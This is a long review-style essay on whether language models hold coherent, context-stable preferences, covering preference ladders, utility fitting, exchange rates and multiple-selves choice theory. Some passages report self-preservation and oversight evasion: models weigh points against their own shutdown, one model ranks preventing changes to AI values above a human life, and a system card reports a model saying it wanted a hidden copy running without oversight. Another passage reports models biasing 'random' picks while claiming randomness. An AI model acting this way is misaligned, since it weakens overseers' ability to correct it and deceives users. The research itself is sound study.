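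The models' answers often failed this consistency test, especially between the two kinds of question. Ford and colleagues compared averages over repeated calls, so random variation between calls can't explain the inconsistency. However, the models were estimating another person's preferences, and the test assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally to that person. Both make the result weaker evidence about any preferences the models themselves have.

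Chetvergov and colleagues had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time, then choose between pairs of them. In the median configuration, the higher-rated response won about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half a win. In one striking exception, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included it. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options and safety.

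Some of these mismatches probably involve close calls. A forced choice produces a winner even if the model barely distinguishes the options. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave pairs of texts average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. When asked more than once to pick the better text, they often changed their answer.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

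A test can also keep the way of asking the same and make the options better or worse. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and A+ is a version of A with more of whatever makes A attractive. If the model prefers A+ to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+ instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function fits them, because A+ would need a score both above and below B's. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work showing that a trader can exploit cycles in language models with a money pump.

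Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" to look for this failure, starting from outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had used to argue that language models have coherent preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, and people reviewed them. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, and they kept only ladders that passed three checks. An example on the MINT research group's page for *Incoherent Values?* has "a human is happy for ten minutes" in the middle, a faint flicker of contentment at the bottom, and happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt at the top.

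Each model then chose between each of the seven steps and each of 30 fixed statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. Every pair had 20 trials, ten in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven steps of one ladder over one statement. A curve passes the monotonicity test if this win rate never falls from one step to the next. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for the alligator statement failed because the win rate fell twice, including at the top of the ladder.

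When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. The table shows the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 and the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend in the expected order.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on | Reliable trend, off / on |
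|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% / 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% / 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% / 66.3% |

Reasoning improved the score at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Larger models didn't consistently score higher, since Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, up from 76.0% without it, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

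A curve fails the test if it dips even slightly at any of its six steps. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a passing curve, with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If these were a model's true probabilities and every trial were an independent draw, chance alone would make the measured curve fail more than half the time. Chance probably had a smaller effect in the actual study, because it used the setting that removes most randomness from the answers, and most win rates were close to 0% or 100%.

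A curve can also dip without a cycle. If the win rate falls from 90% to 80%, both steps still beat the fixed statement, and the preferences can form a consistent ranking. So the 40.5% of curves that failed doesn't measure how often cycles occur.

The test can also be too easy, because a flat curve passes. If a model always picked the first option, each option would win 50% of the time at every step, and the model would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6's average curves were rather flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable trend. The table shows that reasoning also made reliable trends less common in GPT-5.4. The lack of a trend could be sensible, since someone might think that saving a life outweighs ten minutes of any kind of happiness. But some of the improvement from reasoning may come from the models choosing one side more firmly rather than ranking the options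 better.

The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, which was not trained as an assistant. MINT describes this as strong support for the view that base models are mixtures of many personas. That seems premature, because Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its probabilities instead of counting choices. Probabilities almost never tie exactly, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure. By a more lenient measure, only one other configuration's curves followed a steady trend more closely.

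By less strict measures, models generally do respond to improvements. Across all the models, a step's position on its ladder helped predict choices held out of the analysis in about 95% of cases. Ajayi and colleagues still doubt that the remaining failures are noise, because noise should affect all topics equally. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% about personal freedom. But noise flips close choices far more often than clear ones, so a topic with more close choices would fail more often even if the model had one fixed ranking.

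### Trading points against shutdown

A chooser with coherent preferences should also give up more of one thing as the consequences of keeping it get worse. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested this in *Beyond Mimicry* with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought something a model might want to avoid, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power. In the sixth, picking 2 brought free time. The intensity of these added outcomes ranged from 0 to 10, with 50 runs at each level.

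Of the 48 combinations of a model and a version of the game, 23 showed a statistically significant link between intensity and choice. Only five met the criteria for a coherent trade-off (the paper's introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four), and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

The last figure is weak evidence of incoherence. The prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise points, so a model that always picked 3 was following instructions and was completely consistent. The meaning of shutdown at level 5 out of 10 is also unclear. The unstable switching in 45.8% of combinations is better evidence that those models had no settled trade-off between points and the threat.

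### Do stated preferences predict later behaviour?

A preference that appears only in answers to preference questions may be a product of the questioning. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for effects on other behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), they asked five leading models to choose between all pairs of 72 possible donation recipients. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the way of asking made little difference here.

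In separate conversations, the models then advised a user who wanted to donate. Their advice correlated with their stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often when the question involved recipients they preferred less. However, asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers, and the prompt described the decision as subjective. A correlation across 72 recipients can also stay high even if the order of many closely ranked pairs reverses.

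The effect was much less consistent when the preference should not have affected the answer. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. Slama and colleagues found no detectable effect on longer agentic tasks.

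*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) similarly found that utility functions fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of further choices on average, but that the preferences did not work as incentives. *Do LLMs have desires* found that models produced no better work when they had the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

Models' preferences can still affect tasks that shouldn't depend on them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation, and mostly presented the pick as random. In a smaller exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

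## Do a model's values change with the task it is given?

A model's broad priorities stay much the same whether it is answering a bare question or writing a Reddit post. In both tasks, saving a life ranks above receiving money, and receiving money ranks above owing it. But the order of closely ranked outcomes changes with the task, and so do estimates of how much of one thing the model would trade for another.

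### The case for one stable set of values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest case that a model has one stable set of values. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. Each pair appeared in both orders, and most experiments collected ten answers to each prompt. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected pairs to ask about, favoring outcomes that seemed close in value or had been compared few times.

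They then fitted two numbers to each outcome, an average utility μ and a noise scale σ. The idea is that an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve centred on μ, with σ setting its width. The chance of choosing X over Y is then:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ(X)² + σ(Y)²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. This works much like the logistic formula, but it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. If X is 0.8 ahead and both noise scales are 0.6, the model picks X 83% of the time. Doubling both noise scales lowers that to 68%.

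When these numbers predict a model's choices well, one ranking plus noise is a good description of those choices. As models became more capable, the fit improved and cycles became rarer. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. This test is fairly easy to pass with outcomes this varied, since few models will waver between two very different outcomes. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

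Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the same utilities when the prompt changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put the question after a long software engineering log. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also made almost no difference.

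In every version, though, the model was answering a direct question about its preferences. Even when the question followed the software log, the choice had nothing to do with the code. These checks are good evidence that small changes of wording don't scramble a model's values, but they don't show what happens when the choice is part of the model's task.

### From utilities to exchange rates

The best-known results from this method are exchange rates, which estimate how many units of one thing a model treats as equal to one unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of different quantities of each good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve:

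U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *N* is the quantity, *a* is how quickly utility rises with it, and *b* is the utility of a single unit. Two quantities are an even trade when their utilities are equal. They concluded from curves like these that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Do LLMs have desires* found similar patterns in more recent models, which valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe.

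An exchange rate can magnify a modest difference in utility. If both curves have the same *a*, the rate is *e* raised to the power (gap in *b*)/*a*. With *a* at 0.5, a gap of 0.35 gives a rate of two to one, and a gap of 1.15 gives ten to one, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. The rate also comes from comparing two fitted curves, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o would save one Japanese person over nine Americans if asked directly.

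### The same choice inside five tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made the choice part of a larger task, which they call the deployment context. They used five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a vlog (a video diary) and a "neutral" version with only the question. In the four writing tasks, they named the task in a line at the top of the prompt and told the model, in a line after the options, to reason within it. The model could then write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B.

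Earlier researchers had shown that a model's values shift when it plays a character. These prompts didn't assign a character, although the vlog prompt comes close because the model has to write the script in the first person, as the user who will read it.

Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, about half between countries and half between outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues used. Trhlik and colleagues also ran both experiments without the reasoning step and saw the same general patterns.

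The country experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and the other two asked which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts, which made 300 comparisons. The answers differed significantly in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

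The five models also shifted in the same direction. Kerche, Zook and Graham had earlier found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, and they treated this as a built-in feature of generative AI. Trhlik and colleagues found that the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries moved by 1.9 places across contexts on matters of taste, and by 0.4 places on the other two questions. Compared with its own average, each model leaned towards the Global South when writing a vlog and towards the Global North when answering the bare question, a pattern that random variation is unlikely to produce.

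Some of the shifts can't be changes in values, however. Life expectancy is a matter of fact, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about it differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, and its answers about democracy differed in eight. On the four matters of taste, its answers differed less often, in 19 of 40 comparisons. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most when a question has no objective answer, which holds for the five models taken together (40% of comparisons against 31%) but not for Claude. The task evidently also affects how a model recalls or weighs facts.

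### Context compared with rewording and randomness

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded questions and with different temperatures. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), the rate expected by chance.

The task clearly mattered more than the wording for this model, but it's less certain how far that extends, because Trhlik and colleagues ran these controls on one model and only on the country questions. There is no matching figure for utilities or exchange rates. The percentages also measure how often a difference was statistically detectable, not how large it was.

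### A stable ranking with local changes

For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues chose 50 outcomes in six areas: human life, money, animals, world events, AI systems gaining resources, and the model's own shutdown or modification. Each model compared every pair in both orders, ten times each, in every context. The researchers then fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair.

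These two results are compatible. For 50 outcomes, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / 124,950

where *d* is the number of places each outcome moves. A correlation of 0.96 means that the squared moves add up to about 833, or 16.7 per outcome, so a typical outcome can move about four places. If nuclear war stays at the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's stays near the top, plenty of reshuffling in between will hardly lower the correlation.

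The 60.8% also counts an outcome if it moved in any one of ten comparisons. In a single comparison of two contexts, 21.9% of outcomes moved significantly, and the average move was 2.5 places. The moves were concentrated in certain outcomes. If they had been spread evenly and independently, about 92% of outcomes would have moved at least once, rather than 60.8%. In a single comparison, 34% of outcomes about animals moved, compared with 24% of those about human life, 22% of those about the model itself and 7% of those about world events.

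Trhlik and colleagues attribute this pattern to subjectivity, but differences in how close the outcomes' utilities are may explain much of it. The human life outcomes describe the same benefit in seven regions of the world, so their utilities are presumably close together and, as with position effects, easy to reorder. World events range from nuclear war to medical cures, so their utilities would have to shift much more to change order.

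How close the options are in the ranking also matters for the most alarming example. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. If the seven regions are close together in the ranking, a move of a few places is enough to pass most of them. This is still serious for anyone who wants a guarantee that the model puts human life first, because the guarantee would hold in some tasks and fail in others.

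The two teams' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues judged their rewordings by correlations across whole sets of utilities, and Trhlik and colleagues' contexts would also produce high correlations on that kind of test. Nobody has reported how many individual outcomes changed rank under Mazeika and colleagues' rewordings.

Mazeika and colleagues also give a rough idea of what a real change of values looks like. When they told a model that it was a particular politician, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13, compared with 0.98 for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The models and outcomes were different, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with 0.96. Still, asking a model for a Reddit post seems to change its priorities far less than asking it to be someone else.

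### How much do exchange rates move?

Trhlik and colleagues measured the exchange rate between two outcomes by dividing one's utility by the other's, ignoring minus signs, in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest.

In Mistral Small 4, the ratio between the two outcomes' utilities changed at least 155-fold in the most volatile 5% of pairs. Figures like this deserve much less weight than the median, because a small change in a utility near zero can change the ratio greatly. The method sets the utility of "no change" at zero, so any outcome that the model treats as barely better or worse than no change has a utility near zero. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 in every context, while B has 0.05 in one context and 0.01 in another. The ratio of A to B rises from 40 to 200, although B has moved by only 0.04. If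 B had started at 2, the same move would have changed the ratio by about 2%.

Ignoring minus signs can also hide changes. If B went from 0.05 to −0.05, the model would have switched from preferring B to preferring to avoid it, but the measured exchange rate would stay the same.

Dividing by the utility of a large sum of money avoids most of the trouble with zero, provided the model values the money. When Trhlik and colleagues used $1 million, the median shift for human lives was 1.84-fold, and with $100 million it was 1.93-fold. They take this to mean that the price a model puts on a life can nearly double from one context to another.

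That reading treats a ratio of utilities as a price, but utility doesn't rise in proportion to money. On the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues use, if $1 has a utility of zero, an outcome with twice the utility of $1 million is worth $1 trillion. A shift of 1.84 in the ratio could therefore mean a far larger change in price. The ratios also include some sampling noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing real has changed. The median is good evidence that exchange rates depend on context, but it can't be used to estimate how much a price would change.

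For each model, the table gives the number of country comparisons that differed significantly, the share of outcomes that changed rank in at least one pair of contexts, and the median shift in exchange rates.

| Model | Country comparisons that differed | Outcomes that changed rank | Median exchange-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 60 | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 | 60% | 2.15-fold |
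| Qwen3-30B | 21 of 60 | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 70% | 3.68-fold |

The smallest model was the least sensitive to context, and Claude, probably the most capable, was the most sensitive overall. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences, because a model can be very consistent within each task and still respond strongly to the difference between tasks. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because a shift of a given size is easier to detect in a model whose answers vary less. Five models from four developers are too few to establish whether more capable models are more sensitive to context.

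### The bare question is also a context

Trhlik and colleagues argue against treating the answer to the bare question as the model's real preference and the other answers as distortions of it. Even a prompt that just gives two options and asks for a preference looks like a survey or a test, and the model presumably responds as it would to one.

The models' written reasoning supports this. When given the bare question, they wrote in a formal style similar to that of the school essays and hedged more than in any other context. They usually reached a verdict in the final third of their reasoning, compared with around the middle in the news articles.

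The bare question produced somewhat unusual answers. In the country experiment, all five models favoured the Global North more with the bare question than they did on average across the contexts. In the utility experiment, rankings from the bare question differed from those in other contexts by about 2.7 places on average, compared with about 3.0 for the Reddit context and 2.3 for each of the other three contexts.

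This changes how to interpret the earlier results, because Mazeika and colleagues found a coherent set of utilities in a survey-like setting, and people mostly use models for other things. Averaging over many tasks would not produce a neutral answer, because the average depends on which tasks are included and how much each counts. Trhlik and colleagues, for example, left out legal, medical and research writing and used only English prompts.

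A task can also change what the question means. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked owing money noticeably higher when it was writing a Reddit post. Perhaps it cared less about debt, or a large debt makes a better story. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user wants.

### Who is asking, and why

Developers have found similar effects in their own tests. In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities, risks and behaviour. In one test, the model had to choose between saving a user several hours of work and a "welfare intervention", Anthropic's term for a change to the model's own situation, such as having input into its training.

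When the prompt simply asked which the model would prefer, it chose the welfare intervention 59% of the time. When the prompt began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, the figure rose to 83%. With a note saying that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare, it was 91%. (One sentence in the card swaps the last two figures, but the main result and the figures for other models support this order.)

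Rewording had a much smaller effect here too. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and the model departed from its most common answer only 8% of the time. The overall pattern was also stable, as it was for Trhlik and colleagues. Under all three versions of the prompt, Mythos Preview chose welfare interventions more often than Claude Opus 4.6, which chose them more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the alternative was protecting a user from a minor harm such as an insult, Mythos Preview chose the intervention only 12% of the time.

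The rise to 91% may not be a sign of instability, because the note about training gives the model a reason to distrust its first answer. A person with settled preferences might change their mind for the same reason. A change in response to the mention of the welfare team is harder to defend, because the model learns only who is asking.

In another test, Mythos Preview chose which task to complete from pairs drawn from a set of 3,600. Anthropic varied the request, for example by asking casually or by asking which task seemed most enjoyable. The rankings mostly correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, but when the model was asked to pick the most helpful task, the correlation with the standard ranking was 0.48. Helpfulness is a different question, so the lower correlation shows that the model can distinguish what it would choose from what would help most.

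Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, compared Mythos Preview's stated preferences with its choices. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks these statements only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It said it liked creative and complex tasks, yet it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

Anthropic redesigned the welfare test for its next major model, released in June 2026 in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair compares changes to one running copy of the model with changes to every copy. When the alternative was the largest gain in helpfulness, Mythos 5 chose the welfare intervention 9% of the time when it applied to a single copy and 24% of the time when it applied to all copies. A change to every copy is a bigger change, so this difference isn't a framing effect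 and doesn't show whether Mythos 5 is still swayed by who is asking.

The same card does show that a long conversation can change a model's stated opinions. Anthropic picked three conversations, set up as therapy sessions, in which Mythos 5 had drifted away from the Assistant, the default persona its developers train it to express. In one, it said it wanted a hidden copy of itself that would run without Anthropic's oversight. When Anthropic asked its standard interview questions at the end of these conversations, the model rated its circumstances more negatively than in ordinary interviews.

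Anthropic chose these three conversations as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic found little drift on average in its wider tests, and it expects the opinions in its standard interviews to match those of most copies in use. But it also says it does not clearly understand which opinions should count as valid for the model.

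## What does the multiple-selves explanation predict, and what could refute it?

If the multiple-selves explanation allows unlimited selves, or allows any self to be in charge at any moment, it fits every possible pattern of choices and predicts nothing. It becomes testable when it assumes a few selves whose rankings of the options stay the same in every context. A change of context can then alter only how often each self is in charge, so a model's answers to a few questions should predict its answers to many others.

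### Taking turns or bargaining

Selves can take turns choosing alone, or they can bargain over every choice. The same selves will behave differently under the two arrangements.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) models selves that take turns. It starts from a choice function, which lists what someone picks from every possible menu. A set of rankings explains the choice function if, for every menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above everything else on that menu. In one example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining both choices takes two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, because the order of steak and chicken reverses.

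One person who simply wants a good meal could order this way, because a restaurant that serves frog's legs may well have a better cook, which makes the steak a safer bet. The diner's choices therefore don't imply two selves.

de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, model selves that bargain. Suppose someone is choosing between equally priced apartments, and one self cares only about the distance to work while the other cares only about schools. Each self gives an apartment one point for every available apartment it likes less. The person then takes the apartment whose lower score is highest.

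Apartment A has better schools and B is closer to work. When these are the only two options, each gets 0 from one of the selves, so they tie. The table adds apartment C, which is even closer to work than B but has the worst schools.

| Apartment | Distance score | Schools score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

B now wins as a compromise. B would also win if C were slightly farther from work than B and had slightly worse schools, because B would then score 2 and 1 while A still had a 0. People show both patterns in experiments, and psychologists call them the compromise effect and the attraction effect.

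If the same two selves took turns, they would never pick B in the table, since neither ranks it first. A slightly worse version of B would make no difference to them either. In general, when selves take turns at fixed rates, a new option can't make an old one more popular, because each self either keeps its favourite or switches to the newcomer. So if a model chose B more often once C appeared, that would count against selves that take turns at fixed rates. (C could also change which self is in charge, but then the rates aren't fixed.)

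Tests that use only pairwise choices will miss most of this. With two options, the two selves in de Clippel and Eliaz's model either agree, which settles the choice, or disagree, which produces a tie. Their rule also gives both selves equal power and ignores how the options are labelled, so it can't produce a framing effect unless the frame changes the balance of power between the selves. De Clippel and Eliaz mention such extensions but leave them out of the theory.

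The number of selves also depends on how the theory assumes they share decisions. Kalai and colleagues consider a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale. They prove that if the selves take turns, explaining this voter's choices among 10,000 candidates requires more than 9,400 rankings. They suggest that two opposed rankings, balanced against each other in every election, may be a better explanation.

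### Why enough selves can explain anything

The main objection to turn-taking selves is a theorem by Kalai and colleagues. It shows that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choice function over N options, however erratic.

The proof starts with an option *b* that the chooser does not take from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and *b* second. If the chooser takes something other than *b* from a menu, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If the chooser takes *b*, the menu can't be the full one, so it lacks some option *x*. The ranking with *x* at the top then makes *b* the best option available.

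These rankings don't have to reflect anything the chooser cares about. The construction would work equally well for someone who picked from every menu by rolling dice.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost all choice functions need the full N − 1 rankings as N grows. Suppose N − 2 were enough. We can always rewrite the rankings so that each has a different option at the top, which leaves at least two options, *a* and *b*, that top none of them. Some rankings put *a* above *b* and the others put *b* above *a*. Call the smaller group G, and suppose its rankings put *a* above *b*. The chooser can then never take *a* from any menu that contains *a*, *b* and the top option of every ranking in G, because each ranking in G puts its own top option above *a* and every other ranking puts *b* above *a*.

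With 50 options, there are at least 2^24 (about 16.8 million) menus like this. Someone who chose at random would have to avoid *a* on all of them. The chance of that is about e^−339,000, which is still negligible after multiplying by the number of ways to choose *a*, *b* and the top options of G (fewer than 3 × 10^18).

But "almost all" refers to choice functions drawn at random, and real choosers aren't random. It would be a remarkable regularity if two rankings explained a model's choices from every possible menu drawn from 50 options. So the theorem is a problem for theories with unlimited selves, but it makes a theory with two or three selves look more informative.

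Limiting the number of selves isn't enough to make the theory refutable with pairwise choices, the kind researchers usually collect from models. Suppose one self ranks the options in any order and a second ranks them in reverse. Whichever option the model picks from a pair, one of the two selves prefers it. Two selves can therefore explain any set of pairwise choices, including any cycle, if either can take over at any time. The theory also has to restrict when each self is active.

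The multiple-selves explanation of the disease problem has the same weakness. Someone could claim that the word "saved" calls up a cautious self and the word "die" calls up a gambler. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's results, but it would have fitted the opposite results just as well with the two selves swapped. Giving each frame its own self only redescribes the data. The claim would start to explain something if the word "die" also shifted unrelated choices toward what the gambler prefers.

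Bargaining selves have a similar problem. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, find that even theories that specify exactly how the selves' preferences combine into a decision typically have no testable implications unless they limit the number of selves. The working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), estimates that five selves per inconsistency are generally enough to explain the choices, under one extra assumption about the scale of the utility functions.

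De Clippel and Eliaz can make testable predictions because they assume only two selves. For example, suppose a person chooses one option from a menu, or several if they are torn. If an option is then removed from the menu, and it wasn't their only choice, they must still choose at least one of the options they chose before.

Another solution is to let every self influence every choice. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) describes a mother who flips a coin between her two children's favorites among the films available. If she would sometimes rent a film from a large selection, she must also sometimes rent it from any smaller selection that includes it. This prediction can fail, because the theory can't ignore one child whenever that child's ranking doesn't fit.

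Even a small number of selves may be the wrong explanation. Kalai and colleagues discuss a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With 50 slices, it would take six selves, each with its own ranking, to explain the guest's choices, but the guest may just like cake and not want to look greedy. Finding the smallest number of rankings is also difficult. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

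### How consistent selves can produce a cycle

Selves that each rank the options consistently can still produce a cycle when they take turns choosing. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week at an alumni center (A), a business library (B) or a coffee shop (C). She always prefers the place closest to where she is teaching that day.

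| Day | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Friday | C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |

If the student offers each pair equally often on each day, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her combined choices form a cycle, although her preferences on any one day do not. One ranking plus noise can't produce this pattern if she follows the ranking more than half the time on every pair.

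The adviser is still one person with one rule, to minimise walking. So even if a model's choices clearly came from several rankings, a single chooser that responds to context might have produced them.

Mixing rankings can't produce every cycle, however. For any mixture of strict rankings, meaning rankings without ties,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To see why, consider one ranking, counting each true statement as 1 and each false one as 0. The left side could reach 2 only if the ranking put A over B and B over C but not A over C, which is impossible. The left side is therefore at most 1 for every ranking, so its weighted average across rankings is also at most 1.

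In a cycle where each preference has the same probability *p*, the left side is *p* + *p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. This stays within the limit only if *p* is at most two-thirds, so the adviser's cycle is the strongest the limit allows when all the probabilities are equal. A cycle at 90% gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, far over the limit.

The table compares four patterns. "One noisy ranking" means that the chooser follows a single ranking at least half the time on every pair.

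| A over B | B over C | A over C | Left side | One noisy ranking? | Mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.7 | No | No |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |

The 70% row is perhaps the most surprising. It contains no cycle, but a mixture can't produce it, because a mixture that puts A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must put A over C at least 80% of the time.

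The last row shows why staying within the limit doesn't favour several selves over noise, although breaking it can count against turn-taking selves. In Mazeika and colleagues' model, every draw of the noisy utilities produces a ranking of the options, so this kind of noise is also a mixture of rankings. The same is true of the logistic formula.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), which also fits mixtures to models' choices, tests the noise explanation with a stricter condition. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two results. This holds when the noise is equally large for every option, but Mazeika and colleagues let it vary between options. Suppose A and B have utilities of 0.1 and 0 and a noise scale of 0.05 each, while C has a utility of −1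 and a noise scale of 1. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, but A beats C only 86% of the time, which violates the condition. A violation therefore rules out equal noise around one ranking, but not noise that varies between options.

### Applying the limit to language models

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mixtures of rankings could explain the moral judgements of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off. The models decided which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act that physically hurt someone. Each model judged all 21 pairs of seven kinds of wrong at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of judgements across the five models. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model,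 so they didn't need to repeat the questions. With seven kinds of wrong, they had to check more than the limit above, which fully describes mixtures only for up to five options.

A single noisy ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, while a mixture of rankings fitted only 13. No mixture fitted any set from Gemini or Llama 4 Maverick. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that several selves take turns at the same rates for every pair within a set.

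But choices can fail the test for other reasons. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons, so position effects may have pushed some sets over the limit. Errors that are more common on some pairs than on others can do the same. A question about loyalty might also call up a different self from a question about harm. That would save the multiple-selves explanation, but if every question can call up a new self, the explanation could fit any result.

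Averaging made the models look much more orderly. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, both a single ranking and a mixture fitted four of the five models, including Gemini. None of the averaged rankings matched a ranking from an individual set. Opposite answers partly cancel out in an average, which moves the probabilities towards 50%, and three choices with probabilities near 50% are always within the limit. Researchers testing for selves should therefore check each context separately before pooling the data.

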